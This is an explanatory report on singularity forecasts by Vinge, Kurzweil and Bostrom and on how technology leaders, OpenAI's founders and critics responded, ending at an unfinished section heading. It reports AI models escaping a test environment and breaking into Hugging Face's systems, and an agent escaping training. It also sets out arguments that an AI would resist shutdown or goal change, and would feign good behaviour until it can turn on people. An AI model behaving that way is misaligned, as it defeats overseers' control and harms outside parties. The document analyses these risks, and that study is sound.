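# How technology leaders, the media, the public and critics have received forecasts of the singularity and superintelligence

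## What did Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom say would happen?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or follow it. Most versions of the idea depend on superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would presumably come first, although researchers have never agreed on a test for it.

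Three writers shaped the idea as most people now know it. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, predicted when it would happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a detailed and mostly hopeful account of the coming century, above all in books published in 2005 and 2024. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, treated the idea as a safety problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). The three disagree about the timing, what drives the change, and whether anyone should look forward to it, though people often group them together. Whether any of them is right is a separate question from why an executive or a newspaper repeats the forecast and what effect the repetition has. People can use a forecast to sell something, and it can influence where money goes, whether or not it is true.

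### Von Neumann and Good

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The sentence does not refer to intelligent machines. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of them chose the word "singularity", though later writers, including Kurzweil, present the sentence as a quotation from von Neumann.

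The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into these forecasts in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process, in which each version of an AI helps to build a better one, is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

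Good's argument supports the claim that the first machine could design a better second one. It does not establish how much better the second would be or how long the third would take, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow and stop. Most of the later technical dispute is about these questions.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with Good's claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, but only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vinge kept that condition when he quoted the passage, while Kurzweil cut it from the end of the sentence when he used the passage as an epigraph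 in 2005.

### Vinge: thirty years, and not much comfort

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent three decades promising advances within thirty years, so he gave a specific range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

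Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and his main evidence for the date he predicted was the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. But he thought the machines would also need software that would probably take many false starts to write, so he expected self-aware machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

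In Vinge's account, the event is a singularity because greater-than-human minds arrive. Without them, he thought, the world would just get a glut of technical riches. Once such minds are doing the research, they can create still cleverer minds in even less time. He compared the change with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would have the same advantage over people, so he thought forecasting had to stop there. A novelist cannot write convincing dialogue for a character far cleverer than any novelist, and Vinge reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

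Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, he argued, so a government that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also thought confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally let them escape. He expected strict built-in rules to make a machine less capable, so competition would favour less restricted models.

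Vinge wrote that the result could be "pretty bad". Extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening, given the different ways people treat animals. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence, through better interfaces and teams of people and computers, would be safer, but after reviewing the proposals he was no longer sure. Enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite, and because people are shaped by millions of years of competitive evolution, a mind built from scratch might be kinder. He also described a good outcome, with near-immortality and minds that merge and grow, but found that disorienting too. Despite his technological optimism, he wrote, he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

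Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the brain might be ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992. Hardware improvement would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever become conscious.

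### Kurzweil: the curve and the merger

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological progress accelerates because, as in biological evolution, the products of each stage are used to build the next. He added that success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. He criticized other forecasters for assuming that progress would continue at its current pace.

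The arithmetic behind that complaint is simple. If two quantities start at 1, and one grows by 1 every year while the other doubles, both reach 2 after one year. After three years they are at 4 and 8, and an observer could still take them for similar trends. After ten years they are at 11 and 1,024, and after twenty they are at 21 and more than a million.

Kurzweil applied this to progress in general. He estimated that its rate was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the speed it reaches by its end (ten years at double speed, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times) gives 20,460 years. Counting each decade at its starting speed gives half as much. Both figures depend on the claim that "progress" is a single thing with a measurable rate, which is much harder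 to defend than the same claim about computing.

Kurzweil's data on computing came from 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which he plotted by speed per thousand dollars. He found that this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, and Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But chips were already the fifth technology to continue the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and he expected a sixth to take over. He may well be right, but he was extrapolating from four earlier transitions, which don't guarantee another.

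Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration over longer periods is weaker. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and found that the gaps between them shrank steadily. To show that he had not picked the events to suit the curve, he combined fifteen lists by different compilers and found the same pattern. But the compilers all lived near the end of the period he plotted, and people tend to notice and record more milestones close to their own time.

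Kurzweil based his dates on the computing trend. In his 2005 book he expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate a brain by 2010, personal computers to have the same power by about 2020, and good software models of human intelligence to exist by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The book also gave his two best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that the AI of 2029 will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

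Unlike Good and Vinge, Kurzweil expects the billionfold increase to come from a merger of human and machine intelligence. Microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain would interact with neurons and connect them to machine intelligence. The biological part of a person's thinking would stay about the same while the machine part at least doubled every year, so most of the thinking would soon be nonbiological. He considers the resulting civilization still human, because people built it and because reaching past limits is what people do. He promises control over ageing and death, and he calls the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian". The book is plainly hopeful overall, though he includes a chapter on dangers and concedes that the same powers will amplify destructive inclinations. He also rejects the idea that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. He finds it difficult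 to look past that point, "although not impossible", and spends much of the book doing so.

### Bostrom: solve control first

Bostrom gave no date, but wrote in *Superintelligence* that machine superintelligence seemed somewhat likely to arrive this century. He added that his argument did not assume a breakthrough was near. Most of the book is about what happens after superintelligence arrives and the existential risk it poses, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom presents the argument in steps that a reader can accept or reject one at a time.

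In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could be very skilled in this sense and use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom can grant the objection that a truly wise being would see that paperclips do not matter, because a machine without that wisdom would still be dangerous if it planned well. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and is little guide to which ones engineers are likely to build. For that he relies on the further claim that a simple goal, such as computing the digits of pi, is probably easier to install than a concern for human welfare.

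Bostrom's next argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things will usually help an agent whatever its final goal. An agent has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it could then no longer pursue its goal, and a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources also help with almost any goal. Even a modest goal could lead a machine to keep using resources. Bostrom gives the example of a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more certain each time that there were 32. It would have no reason to stop unless the checking interfered with something else it valued. Bostrom adds that people are both possible threats to the machine and physical matter it could use.

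None of that matters much if the machine is weak, so the speed of improvement is the third step. Bostrom's relation is:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a system starts with an intelligence of 1, in arbitrary units, and a recalcitrance of 2, a constant effort of 1 from an outside team raises its intelligence by half a unit a year, to 6 after ten years. If the system does the work itself, and the effort always equals its current intelligence, growth becomes exponential. Intelligence then doubles about every seventeen months and reaches 148 after ten years. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where a system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. He thought the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence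 would more likely take between minutes and a few years than decades.

The result depends on the denominator, recalcitrance. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the self-improving system in the example goes back to gaining half a unit a year and ends at 6, the same level it reached with the outside team. Benthall (2017) raised this objection in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, arguing that a system may find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. He also claimed that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, but Bostrom's book describes it for diet, drugs and other ways of improving human brains. Bostrom argued that recalcitrance would probably stay low for machines, because their owners can add hardware and because a capable system could quickly absorb what people have already written.

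Benthall then argued that a system cannot get much better at prediction just by rewriting its own code. Its calculations can at best be perfectly accurate, its hardware limits its speed, and new data have to come from outside. This seems right for an isolated program. The argument is weaker for a system whose owners keep buying chips and collecting data, and Benthall himself says it is not decisive. No one has supplied units for intelligence or recalcitrance either, so the relation can clarify what people disagree about but cannot settle the disagreement.

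A system that pulls far enough ahead of every rival gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. If its goals are not humane, it has strong reason to resist correction, and it may have behaved well until then only because doing so served those goals. Bostrom warned in 2012 that such a machine would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them. Good behaviour during testing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Designers have to work out how to limit what the machine can do, or how to give it acceptable goals, before anyone switches it on, because they may not get a second attempt.

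### The forecasts side by side

Vinge and Kurzweil gave dates, so their forecasts can be proved wrong if those dates pass without the predicted events. As of December 2026, Vinge's window, which closes in 2030, is still open, and the first of Kurzweil's two dates has not passed. Bostrom's argument is conditional, so no missed deadline can refute it, which makes it more careful than the other two but also harder to test. The three also differ on how much anyone can know in advance. Vinge thought people could know almost nothing, Kurzweil thought they could know a good deal, and Bostrom thought they could predict what a superintelligence would need but not what it would do.

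| | Vinge | Kurzweil | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | None; somewhat likely this century |
| Mechanism | A greater-than-human mind, by any of four routes, takes over the work of progress | Exponential growth in computing, then a merger of people and machines | A system improves itself faster than recalcitrance can slow it |
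| Tone | Awed and uneasy | Hopeful, with dangers admitted | A warning |
| What would count against it | Hardware progress levels off, or 2030 passes with no superhuman mind | Computing power per dollar stops growing exponentially and no new technology takes over, or 2029 passes without human-level AI | Recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, or greater intelligence reliably brings humane goals |

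## How did the forecasts reach the people who run technology companies?

Kurzweil's ideas alarmed Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, well before *The Singularity Is Near* came out. Sun made many of the servers behind the early web. Joy met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after both had spoken at a conference, and said his unease about the coming century began that day. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species.

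Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a government's resources, but Joy thought the new technologies would mostly take knowledge. He also thought their products might copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could do damage that had once required a state. He expected machines to outthink people eventually and worried that a rich few would control them. He proposed relinquishment, an agreement among scientists and companies not to pursue the most dangerous research. Dixon (2000) covered the controversy that October in *Our Technological Future*, subtitled "Star Trek or Terminator?". Elon Musk would put the same choice to a jury 26 years later.

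Joy accepted Kurzweil's account of what machines would be able to do, but not his confidence that people would welcome it. The researchers John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had tunnel vision because he left out the social forces that slow a technology or change its course. Kurzweil asked in his 2005 book whether anyone would tell cancer patients that researchers had cancelled new treatments because somebody might misuse the science. Vinge had already made the more practical objection in 1993 that whoever gives up a useful technology leaves it to somebody else. Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis later came to share much of Joy's fear, and all three went on to build the machines or pay for them.

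### The Singularity Summits and DeepMind

In 2006 Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit, a conference that ran every year until 2012. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with making superintelligence safe. The speakers at the first summit, at Stanford, included Kurzweil, Bostrom and two critics of Kurzweil's vision, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Speakers at later summits included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer.

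Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco. With Mustafa Suleyman, they were looking for money to build AGI at a time when few investors cared about AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis, once the second-best chess player in the world under 14, had prepared for a year and planned to use chess to get Thiel's interest. They met at a cocktail party in Thiel's house, and Thiel and his firm soon agreed to put £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) into the company, DeepMind. Thiel was its first major investor. The history does not mention the summit, but I infer that it played a part in the deal because Thiel and Yudkowsky had started it together, and Hassabis and Legg spoke there in the year they got the money.

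According to Metz and colleagues, the founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world from the risks because they understood them. Suleyman saw no contradiction in this, since the goal was to reduce the harms and still get the benefits. But the argument holds only if a careful group can join the field without drawing in less careful competitors or pushing everyone to move faster.

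Hassabis passed the worry on to Musk. About two years after the party, they had lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. *The control key* (2023), an extract in Time from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reports that Musk sat silent for almost a minute and then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. Metz and colleagues tell much the same story. If this account is right, Musk got his fear of AI from the founder of an AI company, about two years before Bostrom's book appeared.

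A few weeks after the conversation, Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive. Google bought the company in 2014 for $650 million. DeepMind's founders had insisted that nobody use the technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had offered them more money but refused these conditions. Fear of superintelligence therefore affected who bought the company and on what terms. The ethics board first met in August 2015, next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk had made a profit on his shares by then, but he no longer had any say in what DeepMind did.

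### Kurzweil goes to Google

Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 as a director of engineering. He had gone to Page seeking investment in a company based on his theory of the brain, and Page persuaded him to do the work at Google. His job was to improve how computers understand language, and his team later worked on the Gmail feature that suggests short replies. The appointment is weak evidence that Google had adopted his timetable, because he had been building commercial reading machines and speech recognition since the 1970s, and a search company had ordinary reasons to want someone with that record.

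Singularity University is a better example of what business took from Kurzweil. He and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008 on a NASA research campus in California, and Google was among its first corporate backers. It grants no degrees. It sold short courses to executives and ran summer programmes in which students planned companies. The teaching turned Kurzweil's claim that technologies improve exponentially into advice about which industries would change next and how to profit. Executives could use this advice without believing that people would merge with machines in 2045.

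Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates once called Kurzweil the best forecaster of AI he knew. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, and that some independent estimates were much lower.

### Bostrom's readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. The book is dense, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) treats its place on the New York Times best-seller list as a curiosity. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat, and compared developing it to summoning a demon.

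In January 2015, Bill Gates also put himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" during a question session on Reddit, and said he did not understand why some people were not concerned. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be good if people managed it well, and expected the danger to come a few decades later. He still shared Kurzweil's confidence in progress, but now also shared Bostrom's worry about where it led.

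That same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico. A speaker in the podcast *The Scouts* recalls that researchers building AI and people worried about it had mostly not talked to each other, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. The conference brought Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, together with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk. Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe.

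Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies, wrote about the danger at greater length in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post of early 2015. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and said Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the topic. He repeated its argument that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, and compared this to the way people wash bacteria off their hands because the bacteria are in the way, not out of malice. His view of the speed of progress was closer to Kurzweil's. He thought that computing power and human-written programs were improving exponentially and that self-improving software would too, so progress might look slow and then accelerate very sharply.

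Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, called on all governments to regulate the work. Such calls were already common enough that a trade site titled its report *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), and VentureBeat pointed to recent comments by Musk and Gates. Altman wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which assumes that someone can tell them apart in advance. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, and a person might have to approve each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman system would have to do no harm to humanity and detect rival systems without acting against them. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of these rules. He thought a merger of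 humans and machines might be the most hopeful long-term outcome, but he did not expect a good outcome by default.

### Ng and Zuckerberg disagree

Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google's deep-learning group and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought this was premature. In March 2015 he compared working to stop AI from turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody could see a path from the software of 2015 to superintelligence, so there was nothing useful to do about it yet, though he did not claim it was impossible. He also thought the talk distracted people from the jobs AI might soon replace. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Both comparisons depend on how long the preparation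 takes. Altman had argued that his safeguards would need a huge amount of new research, which is a reason to start early even if superintelligence is decades off. Ng could reply that research on an unknown design might be wasted.

In 2016 Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up". He gave priority to disease and violence, which AI might help to reduce, because he thought disaster from AI was far-fetched by comparison. He cited a system that could diagnose skin cancer from a phone as accurately as the best dermatologist. In July 2017 he called people who spread doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk responded that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

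Facebook and Baidu were spending heavily on AI research at the time, under leaders who did not share the fear. Companies could therefore pursue advanced AI without believing in superintelligence. The forecasts probably had more influence on who founded and funded particular laboratories, and on what they promised, than on whether the industry invested at all.

### The founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, less than three months after calling for regulation, Altman emailed Musk. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and perhaps Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from court records. Vinge had also thought that nobody could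 stop it and had drawn little comfort from that, but Altman took it as a reason to propose an AI project.

In June Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. He, Musk, Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Altman also suggested releasing a letter on regulation only after the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all". OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs.

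The emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. They are better evidence of what the founders thought in 2015 than the founders' sworn testimony at the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, when more than ten years had passed and Musk was seeking over $150 billion in damages. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether he was right, so the verdict does not help much with the history.

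Elon Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* gives a fuller version of his account, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told".

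Musk and Page very likely did have an argument of this kind. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place it at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. In their account, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete and the best would win. According to the summary in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes Page as calling digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page seems to have shared Kurzweil's expectation of a merger, but not his assurance that the result would still be human. Musk also saw a use for merging with machines, and testified that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, aims at "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis".

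The date of the quarrel is less certain. If Page used the word in July 2015, the insult may have strengthened Musk's resolve but cannot be the reason OpenAI exists, because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan in June. Isaacson puts the quarrel in 2013. Fortune (2023) follows him and adds that Musk approached Hassabis shortly afterwards, when Google was trying to buy DeepMind. A quarrel in 2013 could have been one cause of OpenAI, but Altman did not write until two years later. Musk and Page often argued about AI, so there may have been more than one such quarrel.

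There is much better evidence for the wish to keep AGI out of Google's hands. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports pre-trial evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. Fortune (2026) reports Altman's testimony that they started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. In February 2016 Musk wrote to his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had earlier told them to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) treats the $1 billion as a pledge by Musk, who gave at least $38 million.

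Musk's testimony about the form of the new laboratory fits the documents less well. He told the jury that he had wanted the opposite of Google, an open-source nonprofit. But in a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, he wrote that it was probably better to have a standard company with a nonprofit alongside it. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* describes other documents that contradicted him.

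Openness was also the part of the plan that readers of Bostrom found hardest to accept. The founders wanted to spread AI as widely as possible. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which the Future of Life Institute republished, Altman argued that many AIs could together stop an occasional bad actor, while nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than the rest. The essay compared spreading AI this way to giving every household instructions for a nuclear bomb. Altman worried about who would use a superintelligence, while Bostrom asked whether anyone could control one at all. If nobody can, making more of them does not help. The essay's criticism is strongest if AI improves very suddenly, because the other AIs would then have no time to respond.

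A correspondent sent Musk the essay in January 2016, and he forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever, who had left Google for OpenAI, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing helped with recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup" to the email.

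By 2017 the founders had begun to worry about one another. They had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and Musk wanted majority control of a for-profit company. In September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, but that the structure under discussion would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied the same day that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He left in February 2018. At the trial, according to Axios, he testified that people could stop AI from "killing us all" only if nobody with a profit motive controlled it. He later conceded that xAI, the AI company he founded, is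 run for profit.

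## What do technology leaders say about the singularity now?

In July 2026, about two months after the trial, Altman and Musk both announced that the singularity had begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) cited both remarks as evidence that the people who build AI expect something extraordinary. But by December Altman was saying that the singularity had not quite started, and Musk has also used the word for a social network and for driving software. Other leaders avoid the word, or forecast something else, which they call superintelligence. Whether or not these leaders are sincere, they disagree about what has already happened, what good will come of it, what could go wrong and what anyone should do.

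### Altman moves the singularity

In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI published a statement called *Governance of superintelligence*. Its opening, reproduced in *Linkpost governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, calls it conceivable that within ten years AI systems will exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The three founders wanted people around the world to set limits on AI systems democratically, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

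Two years later Altman thought the process was under way. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), a blog post of 10 June 2025, opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, and the singularity lies further in. Taken literally, Altman was claiming that people could no longer turn back, not that they had reached the singularity. The metaphor also fits his claim that the world still felt surprisingly normal, because someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon.

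Altman's evidence was that researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without help. He also described two other feedback loops, in which income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots might one day build more robots and the chip factories they depend on. He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026 and robots that could do tasks in the physical world perhaps in 2027. He forecast abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s, but thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

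Altman also wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of exponential curves, but it makes the singularity very hard to date. If a quantity doubles every year, then in any year it is 1,024 times as large as it was ten years earlier, and it will grow by the same factor over the next ten. No year stands out, and the quantity never becomes infinite. A mathematical singularity needs a different curve, such as 1/(T − t), where each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the value goes to infinity at date T. Altman used the name for a gradual process, in which "the singularity happens bit by bit".

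In 2025 Altman named two dangers, the loss of whole classes of jobs and small flaws in AI systems that hundreds of millions of users would multiply. He proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, which he defined as guaranteeing that AI systems work towards what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it will not be. The objection seems fair, since Altman's whole plan depends on solving alignment and he did not explain how to do it.

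By 26 April 2026, Altman was more guarded. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he still expected people to flourish to a degree that is hard to imagine, but he wrote that this was "not guaranteed" and warned that a few companies might control superintelligence. TechRadar compared the two documents and thought the language had softened significantly.

Three months later, Altman was more confident. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast Relentless, in an episode released on 25 July. He said he had waited for this his whole life and expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face to search for material that would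 help them complete the test.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, whether the break-in proved Altman right. Jackson did not think so, because the escaped models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson was judging whether machines had become independent, while Altman was talking about how fast things were changing, so the singularity could have begun by Altman's standard and still be far off by Jackson's.

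Then, on 6 December 2026, Altman appeared on The a16z Show, which belongs to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said that "the SF crowd is right that we are on the eve of the singularity", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near and AI labs need shared limits*. His promises now included space elevators, nanobots and an end to the common cold. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, adds that Altman could not confidently predict what 2029 would be like, because people have no strong intuition about what models much smarter than themselves will do.

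Taken literally, Altman's three statements mean that the point of no return had passed by June 2025, that the singularity was under way in July 2026, and that in December it had not yet begun. They make more sense if he used the word differently each time. In 2025 he meant a smooth process with no break, in July a historic moment that he and his colleagues used to joke about at lunch, and in December something close to Vinge's idea of a point beyond which nobody can forecast. Or he may just have been speaking loosely, since two of the three statements are remarks from podcasts.

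### OpenAI asks for limits

Altman's proposed remedy has changed more clearly than his forecast date. In an interview with The New York Times on 18 November, he said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he and Brockman agreed that handing over control would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards.

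Twelve days later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future by building it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a lab should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

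To measure capability, they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower scores. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Labs can calculate it easily and, if they all use the same text, cannot easily dispute the result. But the proposed limit is supposed to be relative to people, and perplexity does not measure how a model compares with people at research or persuasion. Altman and Brockman would instead base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin points out, they did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

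The 2023 statement had already suggested that labs might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. In the December podcast, Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he had come, with regret, to support a cap. He was not very confident that people could start full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong. Sanders writes that Altman wanted governments to set the limits, but Stanciuc writes that he wanted the labs to agree on them among themselves.

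According to Sanders, Altman wanted AI to stay at a level where "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". On Vinge's definition, that would prevent the singularity, or at least postpone it, so Altman was asking for rules to delay an event that he also said was near. He did not expect to need the rules forever, because he thought people would get smarter too.

### Musk's declarations

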